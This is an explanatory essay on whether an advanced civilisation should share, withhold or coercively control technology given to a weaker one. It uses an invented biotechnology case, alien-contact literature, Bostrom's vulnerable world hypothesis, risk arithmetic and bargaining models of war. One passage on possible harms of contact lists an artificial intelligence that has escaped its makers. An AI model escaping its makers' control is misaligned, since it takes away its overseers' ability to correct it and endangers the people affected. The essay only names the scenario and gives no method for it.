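# Should an advanced civilisation share its technology with a less advanced one?

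## What is the choice between sharing, withholding and intervening?

A society with more advanced technology than another has to decide whether to share it, withhold it, or use force to control what the weaker society gets. Governments have had to make this choice with their neighbours, and astronomers and lawyers have debated how it would apply to hypothetical aliens.

In an invented case, an early industrial society without antibiotics (the recipient) asks a far more advanced one (the giver) for biotechnology. The technology would let the recipient end its infectious diseases, which kill many of its children. But the same equipment and training would let someone there make new diseases that no immune system has encountered.

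Biotechnology is dual-use, meaning that it can be used for both peaceful and destructive ends, and a civilisation that shares it cannot easily share only the peaceful uses. Making a vaccine often requires growing the germ, and learning how to weaken a germ also teaches people something about how to strengthen it.

### Three answers, none of them neutral

The giver can share, withhold or intervene. Giving a weaker society technology or knowledge to raise its capabilities on purpose is called uplift (science fiction also uses the word for making animals intelligent). Withholding means keeping back a technology the giver could share, while using no force. Coercive intervention means using threats, sabotage, war or imposed rule to control what the recipient acquires or how the recipient uses it. In the biotechnology case, the giver might bomb the recipient's first serious laboratories, or it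 might land, vaccinate everybody and run the laboratories under foreign guard. Iain M. Banks's Culture novels depict an advanced society that meddles with weaker ones for their own good.

Withholding technology can harm the recipient, although it seems neutral because it leaves the recipient where it was. The recipient has asked for help, and if the giver refuses, the recipient's children will go on dying of diseases that the giver knows how to cure. Refusal also doesn't stop the recipient's own research. The recipient may still develop the dangerous technology some generations later, with nobody at hand who has handled it before.

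A civilisation that shares its technology contributes to whatever people in the recipient society then do with it, including any epidemics they cause. Intervening by force kills people directly and can create the enemy that the civilisation feared. Withholding also leads to deaths, almost certainly and every year, whereas sharing may lead to none or to a great many in a single season. Much of the disagreement about the question is about how to compare those two kinds of loss.

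Even asking the other side what it wants can have consequences. The attorney Andrew Haley coined the term "metalaw" in 1956 for rules that would bind all intelligent species. He thought the Golden Rule was a poor start, because treating aliens as humans like to be treated might injure or destroy them, and proposed treating others as *they* would have you treat them. *Toward a New ‘Prime Directive’* (2012), an essay on the interstellar exploration site Centauri Dreams, gives an objection from Robert Freitas, another writer on metalaw, that learning what others want requires dealing with them, which may itself harm them. That difficulty doesn't arise in the biotechnology case, because a government has already asked for the technology, but nobody knows whether its subjects or neighbours would have asked for it.

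An advanced civilisation can also combine sharing, withholding and intervening. It might ship vaccines, refuse to train anyone, and threaten to destroy any laboratory the recipient builds on its own.

### What can change hands

"Technology" covers several things, and they differ in whether the giver can change its mind afterwards.

| What the giver transfers | In the biotechnology case | Can the giver undo it? |
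|---|---|---|
| Products: finished goods and services | Vaccine doses, drugs, visiting doctors | Largely. It stops the supply and stocks run out |
| Know-how: the ability to make, alter and repair a product | Local people who can culture microbes and change their genes | No. It can stop teaching, but it cannot unteach |
| A whole industry | Factories, toolmakers, suppliers, schools that train the staff | Only by force, and the trained people remain |
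| Scientific knowledge | The germ theory of disease, genetics | No. Copies cost almost nothing |

The most important distinction is between giving a product and giving the know-how to make it. A dose of vaccine protects one person, and an early industrial society could learn very little by studying the vial. A society only a few decades behind the giver might learn a lot, so products are a safe substitute for know-how only while the gap is wide. Stopping the supply also does harm, because by then people depend on it.

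Transfers that the giver cannot undo are also the ones most likely to spread. A trained microbiologist, for example, can emigrate or teach others. Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to more holders, including spread the giver never intended. Givers try to limit it with safeguards, which are inspections, accounting and technical locks that keep a shared technology to its agreed use. An inspector can count fermenters much more easily than assess what people understand.

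This helps to explain why writers on extraterrestrial contact worry so much about gifts. Radio can carry knowledge but not vaccines or factories, and knowledge can't be taken back once it is shared. *Speculations on the First Contact* (2000), by the Argentine radio astronomer Lemarchand, repeats a calculation by the Soviet scientist Nikolai Kardashev that a civilisation able to use the whole output of its star could send the contents of 100,000 average-sized books across the galaxy in 100 seconds of transmission. Since a message and its reply take a century to pass between planets 50 light-years apart, the sender could hardly see a mistake in time to correct it.

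### Safe for whom?

People who ask whether it is safe to share may be thinking of different dangers. A transfer is safe for the recipient if it does not leave the recipient's own people worse off, for example through a laboratory epidemic or the collapse of their institutions. It is safe for the giver if the recipient does not use the technology, or the strength that comes with it, against the giver. It is safe for third parties if it harms no one else, especially neighbouring peoples, who never asked for the technology. A transfer can easily be safe for one party and dangerous for another. For example, an engineered plague might pose no threat to a giver with excellent medicine but a mortal threat to the recipient's neighbours.

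*Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) is the broadest catalogue of the possibilities. This scenario analysis describes many possible courses of events without forecasting any of them, and sorts the outcomes into beneficial, neutral and harmful. Humanity is the weaker party, because radio on Earth is only about a century old and anyone able to reach us has probably used it for longer.

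Merely discovering that aliens exist would have some benefit. Cooperative aliens might go on to discuss mathematics and physics, or help with hunger, poverty and disease, and a first message might explain how to avoid technological catastrophe. Baum and colleagues sensibly note that physics and chemistry probably hold everywhere, but alien knowledge is less likely to help with human social problems. Neutral outcomes include aliens watching while staying hidden. Harmful outcomes range from conquest to accidents caused by well-meaning visitors, such as an imported disease or an artificial intelligence that has escaped its makers.

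One of the accidents closely resembles the biotechnology case. The aliens send information about their biology so that humans can protect themselves against alien diseases, and humans use it to create a disease, by mistake or on purpose. Baum and colleagues note that if humans did this on purpose, the intent would be human and not alien. The blame may then fall on the humans who made the disease, but its victims are harmed either way, and a giver who could foresee the misuse is still responsible for having sent the message.

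They also describe the opposite danger. A civilisation that cares equally about all civilisations might see humanity as a fast-growing species that may one day destroy others, and strike early because a spreading species becomes harder to stop. This would be coercive intervention for the sake of third parties. Even aliens who are neither cruel nor selfish could reason this way if they doubted that humanity would change course.

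The catalogue lists more harms than benefits, but Baum and colleagues warn that this does not make harm likely. They give no probabilities or magnitudes. For brevity, they also leave out how contact would affect the aliens, so the catalogue barely covers the giver's safety. It is useful as a checklist but not enough to decide whether to share. Deciding the biotechnology case on lives alone would require at least the number of yearly deaths from disease, the chance that somebody misuses a laboratory, and the number of people such misuse would kill.

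The recipient may also be several parties who distrust each other. *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* (Wright, Haramia and Swiney, 2022), a paper on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), discusses an earlier argument by Wisian and Traphagan that governments might try to monopolise communication with an alien civilisation, and that the attempt could lead to war. Even if this is unlikely, in the biotechnology case a giver that answers one government changes the position of all that government's rivals before any laboratory work begins.

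### From *Star Maker* to the Prime Directive

Nobody knows when people first wondered whether to give a weaker neighbour their weapons or medicine. For contact between worlds, the discussion may have begun with Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937). Centauri Dreams' *Life Elsewhere?* (2024) credits the novel with first suggesting that intelligent races might observe younger civilisations without interfering.

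The best-known rule of this kind is the Prime Directive in the television series *Star Trek*, first mentioned in the original series' opening season. It binds the crews of Starfleet, the exploring service of an interstellar federation. Michaud (2015), in *The Prime Directive*, quotes the version from a 1968 episode, which forbids crews to identify themselves or their mission, interfere with a planet's social development, or mention space or other worlds. Michaud, a former American diplomat, also reports a version that forbids introducing superior knowledge or technology to a society that cannot handle such advantages wisely. The 2012 essay in Centauri Dreams reproduces a longer version, which requires crews to follow the rule even if they die as a result, and excuses them only when they are repairing an earlier violation or an accidental contamination.

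That longer wording gives two separate reasons: each species has a right to live in accordance with its "normal cultural evolution", and the recipient might misuse what it gets. The difference matters a great deal in the biotechnology case because the recipient asked for help. Asking is one way of exercising a right to run your own affairs, so the appeal to rights gives the giver much less reason to refuse than if nobody had asked. The danger of misuse remains, but assessing it means judging whether the recipient is wise enough, and the essay questions whether a visiting crew could do that in the short time of a first contact. Critics object more bluntly that the rule lets people die whom a crew could save.

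Meanwhile, in 1970, the Austrian lawyer Ernst Fasan built on Haley's work to draw up a more flexible set of eleven rules of metalaw. They grant all intelligent races equal rights in principle and require each to avoid harming the others. Preserving one race takes priority over developing another, which seems to let a giver refuse when its own survival is at stake. Under the last rule, helping another race is a basic ethical principle but not a legal duty, so a giver could withhold the biotechnology without breaking Fasan's rules, though it would need to justify the decision ethically.

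### The zoo hypothesis

Astronomers came to the subject through the Fermi paradox. If life is common, extraterrestrials should have arrived long ago, yet nobody has seen a trace of them. Crawford's *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) puts the average head start of other technological species at about 2.5 billion years, assuming that life is common and that technology takes as long to evolve elsewhere as it did on Earth. John Ball's *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973) suggested that extraterrestrials may be nearly everywhere, and may have set the Earth aside as "a wilderness area or zoo".

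The hypothesis explains an advanced civilisation's silence but does not by itself justify it. Ball (1985), in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, takes up a possible justification from Kuiper and Morris (1977), who claim that full access to a superior civilisation's knowledge would cut short humanity's further development. Ball adds that he would rather do research than be a perpetual pupil. This gives some reason to refuse a physicist the answer to a problem, but hardly any to refuse a parent who wants a vaccine.

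Ball also grants that contact often destroys the weaker culture, but he argues that this happens only when the two are close enough in development to exchange ideas or compete for the same resources. Across a vast gap, there may be little danger. If he is right, risk does not simply grow with the size of the gap, and the biotechnology case would be dangerous because the recipient is far enough behind to lack experience of the technology but close enough to use it.

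Crawford regards the zoo hypothesis as the most plausible explanation for why we see no other civilisations if the galaxy has many. The main objection, which he also gives, is that many independent civilisations would have no reason to all follow the same rule. He therefore suspects that technological species are rare. The same objection applies to any policy of withholding technology, because the policy fails as soon as anyone else who has it decides to share.

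### Lex Galactica

Lemarchand's 2000 essay tries to show why they might nevertheless all keep the rule. It starts from what the astronomer Carl Sagan called technological adolescence, the period in which a civilisation can destroy itself and has not yet learned how to avoid doing so. Lemarchand argues that superior technology combined with inferior morals is unstable and ends in self-destruction within perhaps a hundred thousand to a million years, so the old civilisations are the ones that reformed their ethics. He expects those ethics to resemble Immanuel Kant's, in which one acts only on principles that could hold as universal laws and respects the will of others who do the same. Extended to other planets, this becomes a policy of not interfering with the development of younger societies, which he calls *Lex Galactica*.

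On this view, young civilisations would get very little practical information, because technology thousands of years ahead of their own could destroy them if terrorists or deranged leaders obtained it. Lemarchand (2008) expects the same in *Counting on Beauty*, with looser limits for older civilisations that have already proved stable. *Lex Galactica* still allows sharing later. The advanced society might first send a beacon, a plainly artificial signal with no content, or perhaps a piece of its art. The younger society reveals itself by answering, and the senders release knowledge suited to its needs only after assessing its technical and ethical level. Earth's own broadcasts had travelled only about 70 light-years when Lemarchand wrote, so civilisations farther away could not yet have assessed humanity and would not be justified in sending it anything dangerous.

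The argument's weak point is the inference that a civilisation that survives its adolescence will adopt Kant's ethics. It might survive under a competent tyranny, or because one faction disarmed all the rest, and neither would make it respect strangers. Billingham reports in *Who Said What* that, at the 1999 seminar where Lemarchand presented these ideas, the psychologist Douglas Vakoch observed that the scenario assumes alien ethics something like our own. Using Kant to justify withholding is also awkward, because he used the same test of universal law to derive a duty to help people in need.

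Sagan started from the same dangerous adolescence but drew the opposite conclusion. He expected advanced societies to seek out emerging ones and send them information that would help them last longer. Jill Tarter, a leading figure in the search for alien signals, similarly said at the seminar that the most important thing to receive would be advice on surviving one's technological infancy. Sagan and Tarter differ from Lemarchand on whether the knowledge that saves a young society can be separated from the knowledge that would let it destroy itself. Some of it can be separated in the biotechnology case. Advice to keep sewage out of the drinking water would save many lives without giving anyone a weapon, but the separation is far harder for gene editing.

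### The same choice on Earth

The same choice arises on Earth. A state with nuclear technology can sell reactors to a state without it, refuse to, or bomb a reactor that the other state is building. The governments and companies that lead in frontier AI, the most capable AI models at a given time, have similar options towards everyone behind them. Because these parties live close together, the consequences can always reach third parties. The giver can also send machines and inspectors, whereas an alien civilisation could send only a message. It can see within years what the recipient has done with the technology.

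## How could a well-meant transfer harm the society that receives it?

Suppose the giver in the biotechnology case agrees to help, asks for nothing in return, and sends teachers with the equipment. The recipient could still end up worse off than if the giver had refused, even if the recipient's government also means well.

### How a gift can do harm

A transferred technology can do harm even if only a few people misuse it. Most of the microbiologists the giver trains will make vaccines, but a few people in any large population want to kill strangers, and the more people the giver trains, the more likely it is to train one of them. The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo sought weapons that could kill nearly everybody. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) thinks such weapons are probably far easier to develop now than they were for the cult in the 1980s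 and 1990s.

Transferred technology can cause harm by accident. Nielsen mentions researchers who accidentally made mousepox far deadlier. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, describes a laboratory microbe that caused a worldwide pandemic in the late 1970s and whose descendants circulated for 30 years. A society that has never run a high-security laboratory would probably have more such accidents than the giver, and fewer hospitals to cope with them.

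A transfer also changes who has power inside the recipient society. Whoever distributes the vaccine decides whose children live, and a ruler could supply the loyal provinces first. Even simple goods can shift power. Missionaries disrupted one Aboriginal Australian society by handing out steel axes, because its older men had controlled the stone ones. Māori groups that acquired muskets early used them against groups that had few or none. Biotechnology could do more harm, because a government that could vaccinate its supporters could release the disease in a rebellious province, which would have been too reckless without the vaccine.

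Dependence does harm more slowly. Say the giver ships vaccines for thirty years and then a quarrel or a war stops the shipments. Children born after the last shipment have no protection, and the midwives and quarantine officers who knew how to manage the disease have retired. There are also more people to infect. Sotos expects that medicine will typically have made the population large, dense and mobile by the time a civilisation develops dangerous biotechnology, and epidemics spread best in those conditions. Reducing dependence usually increases the risk of misuse, and vice versa. The giver could teach the recipient to make its own vaccine, but far more people would then be able to misuse the know-how.

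People can come to depend on the giver's knowledge as well as its goods. Baum and colleagues describe a scenario in which friendly aliens let humanity accept or reject their knowledge, but human culture still collapses because people lose heart when they compare their own achievements with the aliens'. They suggest that considerate aliens might therefore reveal themselves gradually.

The recipient may also lack the institutions that keep a technology's risks tolerable. A society that develops biotechnology over a century also acquires safety inspectors, disease registers, judges who can follow expert evidence, and scientists who will report a careless colleague. The giver could deliver a working laboratory within a year, but it could hardly deliver those safeguards.

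### The urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019), is the best-known account of how a technology might ruin a society that acquires it. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are moderately harmful ones or mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy.

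His main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In the alternative history, anybody could cause a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could hardly confiscate all the world's glass, metal and batteries, and if they tried to suppress the physics, other scientists would rediscover it, so before long somebody would start destroying cities.

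The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, civilisation will at some point acquire capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everybody condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where states' vital security interests are at stake.
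- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few of them, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting more than a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

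Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability. In Type-1, destruction becomes too easy, as with the glass-and-battery bomb. Destruction need not be very easy if each act does enough damage. If five semi-skilled people working for a year could make a germ that killed billions, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few more years. This type is closest to the misuse that a giver of biotechnology would fear.

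In Type-2a cases, a few powerful actors gain an incentive to cause mass destruction. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which the superpower that struck first would have survived almost unharmed, so each had reason to strike for fear that the other would. The government that vaccinates its supporters and infects its enemies has the same kind of incentive. In Type-2b cases, many people each do slight damage that adds up to devastation, as would happen if the climate were several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it is. Antibiotics pose a mild version of this problem, since each unnecessary dose helps resistant microbes spread.

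Type-0 is a hidden risk that surprises people who took ordinary care. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that the lithium-7 in the bomb would not contribute. The fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom points out that scientists on the wartime bomb project had earlier calculated whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and that it was lucky they got that calculation right.

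An early industrial recipient is deeper in the semi-anarchic condition than the modern world is, because its police have no forensic laboratories and it may have no arms treaties with its neighbours. Bostrom's general remedies are extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He illustrates the policing with a society in which everyone wears a camera and microphone around the neck, and concedes that such a system could make oppression more likely. A recipient might therefore avoid an epidemic only by building a police state, which would be another harm from the transfer.

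### When the giver knows the colour of the ball

In Bostrom's urn, nobody knows a ball's colour before drawing it, but a giver has already drawn this one and lived with it. The Type-0 surprises should mostly disappear, since the giver can say what went wrong the first time. The giver can also choose the order in which the recipient gets things. Bostrom wants protective technologies to arrive before the dangerous ones they protect against. He admits that this makes little sense if every colour comes as a surprise, but it makes much more sense for a giver who knows the colours. That knowledge also makes the giver more responsible than an inventor who draws a black ball by bad luck, because the giver chooses to hand it over.

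A giver knows how a technology turned out at home, but it may turn out differently elsewhere. Nielsen discusses "recipes for ruin", which are cheap, simple ways for a small group with ordinary education and resources to do catastrophic damage. Whether a technology provides such a recipe depends partly on the surroundings, since a germ that is deadly to one population may do nothing to another that is immune. It also depends on what came first, for example whether a society built missile defences before or after many of its rivals had missiles. A giver that has had universal vaccination for two centuries may sincerely regard gene editing as beneficial, even though it could be dangerous to a society without that protection.

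Bostrom suggests that European inventions for crossing oceans and projecting force could count as a "black ball", his term for a civilisation-destroying technology, for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, though not for the Europeans. This is weak evidence about gifts, because the harm came from what Europeans did with the inventions, not from indigenous people acquiring them. But it does show that a technology's effects on its inventors are a poor guide to its effects on everyone else.

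The giver may not even know how dangerous the technology was in its own history. A civilisation that survived a 50% risk of destruction has much the same history books as one that ran almost no risk. Bostrom cites an estimate that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war, while other scholars hold that the danger was always very low. If people who lived through the Cold War can't agree on this, a giver should be modest about how well it understands its own past. A giver that had already helped ten other societies would have much better evidence of the danger.

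### How the risk grows with the number of holders

Suppose that 200 independent groups in the recipient society can use the technology, and that each has a 0.1% chance per year of misusing it catastrophically. The chance that none of them does so in a given year is 0.999^200, or about 82%, so the yearly risk of at least one catastrophic misuse is about 18%. If only one group could use the technology, the risk would be 0.1%.

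Over ten years the chance of avoiding a disaster is 0.999^2000, or about 13.5%, so the risk is about 86%, compared with about 1% for a single holder. No group in this example is reckless, and each would probably go centuries without causing a disaster.

Sotos uses the same arithmetic to estimate how long civilisations last. If *E* is the number of holders and *P* is each one's yearly chance of triggering a catastrophe, a civilisation's chance of surviving *y* years is (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*). It has an even chance of lasting about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years, which is three and a half years in the example. Halving the number of holders therefore helps about as much as halving *P*. *P* includes ineptitude and accidents as well as malice. *E* counts only those who could make and deliver the weapon, and good defences lower it.

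To roughly estimate *E* for biotechnology on Earth, Sotos counted the people who published scientific articles on genetic techniques over eight years. He found more than 1.5 million, almost 180,000 of whom had written at least five. These people cannot end civilisation today, but a new discovery might quickly give some of them the means. If 10,000 people had it, and each had a one in ten million chance per year of using it, the risk would reach 1% in about ten years. The count is reliable enough, but *P* is a guess, and the results depend on it as much as on *E*.

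The calculation also assumes that the groups act independently, which they might not. Suppose all 200 would misuse the technology only on the orders of one dictator, who has a 0.1% chance per year of giving them. The yearly chance of a disaster is then 0.1%, as with a single holder, but any disaster is 200 attacks at once. The expected number of attacks is the same as for independent groups, one every five years on average. Central control is therefore much safer if a single attack would ruin the society, but no safer if the society could absorb attacks one at a time. Groups can also be linked by imitation, which doesn't change the chance of a first attack, but Bostrom expects that one attack would give other people everywhere the idea.

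The giver may also not know *P*. Suppose there is an even chance that nobody in this society would ever misuse the technology, and an even chance that each group's yearly risk is 0.2%. The average yearly risk is still 0.1%, but the ten-year risk falls to about 49%, because in half of the cases nobody ever misuses the technology.

| Who holds the technology | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
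|---|---|---|
| One holder at 0.1% a year | 0.1% | 1% |
| 200 independent groups at 0.1% each | 18% | 86% |
| 200 groups that only ever act together | 0.1% | 1% |
| 200 groups, all at 0% or all at 0.2%, with even odds | 16% | 49% |

Sotos says that a spread of values for *P* around the same average makes survival less likely. That is true if the groups differ from one another, because one fanatic among 200 careful groups is enough, but not if the uncertainty is about the whole society, as in the last row. In that case, ten quiet years would raise the chance that the society is the harmless kind from 50% to about 98%, but the giver would learn this only after handing over know-how that it can't take back.

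### Must a society earn a technology by inventing it?

Because they worry about missing institutions, people sometimes argue that a society should have only the technology it can invent for itself. This rule has some merit. New technologies are often so clumsy and expensive that only a few specialists can use them for the first several years, and Bostrom notes that this gives a society time to screen those specialists and prepare other defences. A society that receives a mature technology skips that stage. In a 1955 essay that Nielsen quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann blamed the dangers of technology largely on the speed of progress, and thought safety could come only from "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". A society that receives a century of biotechnology at once has had no chance to make those decisions.

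But the inventors were often unready too. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and twelve years later the United States dropped atomic bombs on two cities. Many of the scientists who built the bomb wanted international control of atomic energy, but they had little influence. The Soviet Union had its own bomb by 1949, and by 1986 the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads. It is hard to see how either country had earned them. Most citizens of an inventing country have no part in the invention, and their grandchildren receive it much as a foreigner would.

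A recipient has an advantage over an inventor because the giver can warn it of dangers. The Castle Bravo team were among the world's most experienced bomb designers, yet a visitor from a more advanced civilisation could have corrected their mistake with one sentence about lithium-7. But warnings have limits. Szilard wanted other physicists to stop publishing on chain reactions, and Bostrom describes his dilemma. Few would listen unless he explained why, but explaining would spread the idea. A giver that lists the experiments nobody should do has the same problem. Habits, such as reporting one's own accidents, are also harder to pass on than facts.

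Inventing a technology therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for handling it well. Inventors usually get more time than recipients do, and a giver could provide some of that time by going slowly. If the giver trained 20 groups a year instead of all 200 at the start, the ten-year risk in the example above would fall only from 86% to 67%, and from then on it would be 18% a year, as before. Going slowly helps much more if the recipient uses the years to build inspectorates and hospitals, so that each group becomes safer and each accident kills fewer people.

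### When does wide access help defenders more than attackers?

The calculation so far includes only the danger from each new holder, but people who can alter germs can also detect outbreaks and make vaccines. If they do enough of this, 200 laboratories might be safer than one. Whether they are safer depends on the offence-defence balance, the relative advantage of attackers and defenders. The term comes from the study of war. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann compare the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

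Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, apply the idea to publishing knowledge. Publishing helps attackers less if they would have found the knowledge anyway or couldn't use it. It helps defenders more if a solution exists, many of them will work on it, and it is easy to spread. Software flaws often meet these conditions, because programmers can usually write a fix within weeks and computers install it automatically. Flaws in physical locks don't meet them. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys.

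Shevlane and Dafoe point out that there is still no vaccine against HIV, so publishing a way to make a virus may help attackers while giving defenders little to work with. According to Sotos, defenders against a new disease have to detect it, identify the germ, and develop, test, manufacture and distribute a remedy, all before the disease takes hold. Influenza alone has about 880 million variants that differ in two letters of its genetic code, though only a small fraction would behave differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity. In an early industrial society, attackers' advantage would probably be larger, because people would have to carry every remedy to every village on foot or by rail.

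*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) observes that nearly everyone with a computer needs to defend it while relatively few people attack, so defenders gain a lot by sharing what they learn. Attackers also don't always win when both sides have equal tools. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports contests in which AI agents attacked and defended computer systems. When defenders got credit only for defences that kept their systems running, there was no statistically significant difference between the two sides. These contests show little about germs, because defenders have no quick repair for them.

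The amount of technology transferred matters too. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found, using simple models of invasions and cyberattacks, that growing investment favours offence while investment is low and defence once it is high. For instance, if an attacker and a defender both search the same software briefly for flaws, the attacker will find some that the defender missed, but very few if both search thoroughly. If biotechnology works similarly, a small transfer could be more dangerous than a large one, although nobody seems to have shown that it works this way. A shift towards defence can also make things worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a strong advantage and worst when offence has a moderate one, because deterring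 attacks is then expensive and the wars that do happen are large.

The best argument for wide access is that attackers may get the technology anyway. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, makes this argument with a mathematical model of AI releases, but the reasoning is general. Withholding delays only those who have no other way to get something equivalent. With Commey's illustrative numbers, a sophisticated attacker would need 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and an ordinary defender 1.43 years. After one year, the attacker has a 61% chance of having one and the defender 50%, so withholding has delayed the defender more. But release also helps casual attackers who would never have found a substitute, and it may cause irreversible losses. Commey shows that either effect can make withholding the better policy.

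The argument for wide access has little force in the biotechnology case as long as the giver is the only source, because a refusal keeps the technology from attackers as well as doctors. Shevlane and Dafoe add that publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply knowledge but not to discover it. After a few years of the giver's teaching, that would describe most of the recipient's scientists, including any who meant harm. The argument becomes much stronger once a second civilisation offers the same technology, or once the recipient's own researchers are close to inventing it.

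## Why might sharing endanger the giver?

Suppose the giver hands over its biotechnology and none of the disasters happens. Two generations later, the recipient has a larger, healthier and richer population, and many microbiologists who could make a weapon if their government asked. Even if it does not want to attack anybody, it can now win disputes that it used to lose, and some of those will be with the giver.

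### The commitment problem

Because war is destructive, two states would both do better to agree beforehand on whatever division fighting would produce. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why even rational governments sometimes fail to reach such a deal. One reason is that each side hides its real strength or resolve to get better terms. Another is the commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some deal to war, but at least one of them will later have a reason to break it and nobody can stop it.

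The problem arises when power is shifting. A rising state would gladly promise not to exploit its future strength, because it wants to avoid an attack while it is still weak. Its rival has little reason to believe the promise, because the rising state will be able to demand more once it is stronger and will gain by doing so, however sincere its leaders were. On Fearon's account, a declining state may start a war because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it does not expect to be attacked.

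A giver is like the declining state, except that it causes its own decline. Finland faced a similar choice in 1939, when the Soviet Union asked it for some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a costly war. Fearon thinks Stalin's inability to commit to not doing so may have helped cause the war. The islands mattered because whoever held them would be stronger in the next dispute, and the same is true of know-how.

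### A bargaining example

Suppose the giver and the recipient are dividing a prize worth 1, which stands for everything they might quarrel over, such as fishing grounds and trade routes. The winner of a war would take the whole prize, but the war would do each side damage worth 0.1. Before the transfer, the giver would win with probability 0.9.

Before the transfer, the recipient can therefore expect 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 from a war. It would accept even a division that gave it nothing, so the giver can keep the whole prize. After the transfer, each side would have an even chance of winning, and the recipient could expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from a war. It would reject any smaller share, so the giver could keep at most 0.6 of the prize.

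The transfer also creates wealth. Say it multiplies both the prize and the costs of war by 1 + *g*. The giver can then hold at most 0.6(1 + *g*), and if it is purely self-interested it will share only if

0.6(1 + *g*) > 1, so *g* must exceed about 0.67.

Any positive *g* would make the two societies richer in total, so many of the transfers the giver will refuse could have benefited both. For example, if *g* is 0.5, the prize grows to 1.5. Both sides would gain if the giver took 1.1 and the recipient took 0.4, and the recipient would willingly agree to that split. But once it had the technology, it could demand 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, leaving the giver with 0.9, less than the 1 it started with. The recipient can't compensate the giver in advance either, because it starts with no share of the prize.

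The result depends most on how far the transfer shifts the odds of victory. If the giver's chance of winning fell only to 0.8, it could hold 0.9(1 + *g*), and *g* would need to exceed only 0.11. The example also assumes that the giver always gets the best terms the recipient would accept. If the recipient instead always got the best terms the giver would accept, the giver would hold 0.8 before the transfer and 0.4(1 + *g*) afterwards, so *g* would have to exceed 1. If the prize grew but a war still cost each side only 0.1, *g* would have to exceed 0.8. Finally, the example assumes that no outside power can enforce an agreement, and such a power would remove the problem altogether.

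If the capability gap stays vast after the gift, sharing may not endanger the giver. Suppose sharing lowers the giver's chance of winning a war from 99.9% to 95%. The recipient would still expect to lose more than it gained by fighting, so the giver could still keep everything the two might fight over, and would benefit from any growth in it. The biotechnology case might be like this if the giver is centuries ahead.

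However, a recipient can gain leverage even if it would probably lose a war. Suppose its germs could kill enough people to raise the giver's losses in a war from 0.1 to 0.5. Even with a 90% chance of victory, the giver could then expect only 0.4 from fighting, and a recipient that bargained hard might offer it no more than that. A giver that is far ahead in weapons is therefore safe only if it is also far ahead in defences against the technology it shares.

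### Absolute and relative gains

The giver in the example cares only about its absolute gains, meaning how much it ends up with. A state that cares about relative gains, meaning how much it gains compared with the other side, may refuse a deal that benefits both because the other side benefits more. A giver might also care about the recipient for the recipient's own sake.

These attitudes can all go into the same calculation. Let *w* be the value the giver puts on each unit the recipient gets, compared with a unit of its own. The giver shares if (0.6 + 0.4*w*)(1 + *g*) > 1.

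| How the giver regards the recipient's share | *w* | Growth needed before it will share |
|---|---|---|
| As good as its own | 1 | Any growth |
| Half as good as its own | 0.5 | More than 25% |
| With indifference | 0 | More than 67% |
| As a loss, half as important as its own gain | −0.5 | More than 150% |
| As a loss, as important as its own gain | −1 | More than 400% |

Sharing is much easier to justify if the giver cares about the recipient, even though caring does nothing to solve the commitment problem. The giver still loses part of the prize, but it minds less because the recipient has it.

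A government can worry about relative gains without being spiteful. The indifferent giver in the table doesn't mind if the recipient gets richer, but it refuses a transfer that would enlarge the prize by half because the recipient could use its new strength to make demands. If neither side could use force against the other, an indifferent giver would not have this reason to refuse.

### Would the giver go to war to stop the shift?

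Refusing to share does not make the giver safe, because the recipient may invent the technology or get it from somebody else. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) models two states that bargain each year, while either may acquire a new military technology by chance. In the model, a state that alone has the technology attacks to keep its lead only if the expected shift in power is larger than the combined losses both states would suffer in a war, and is likely enough to come soon.

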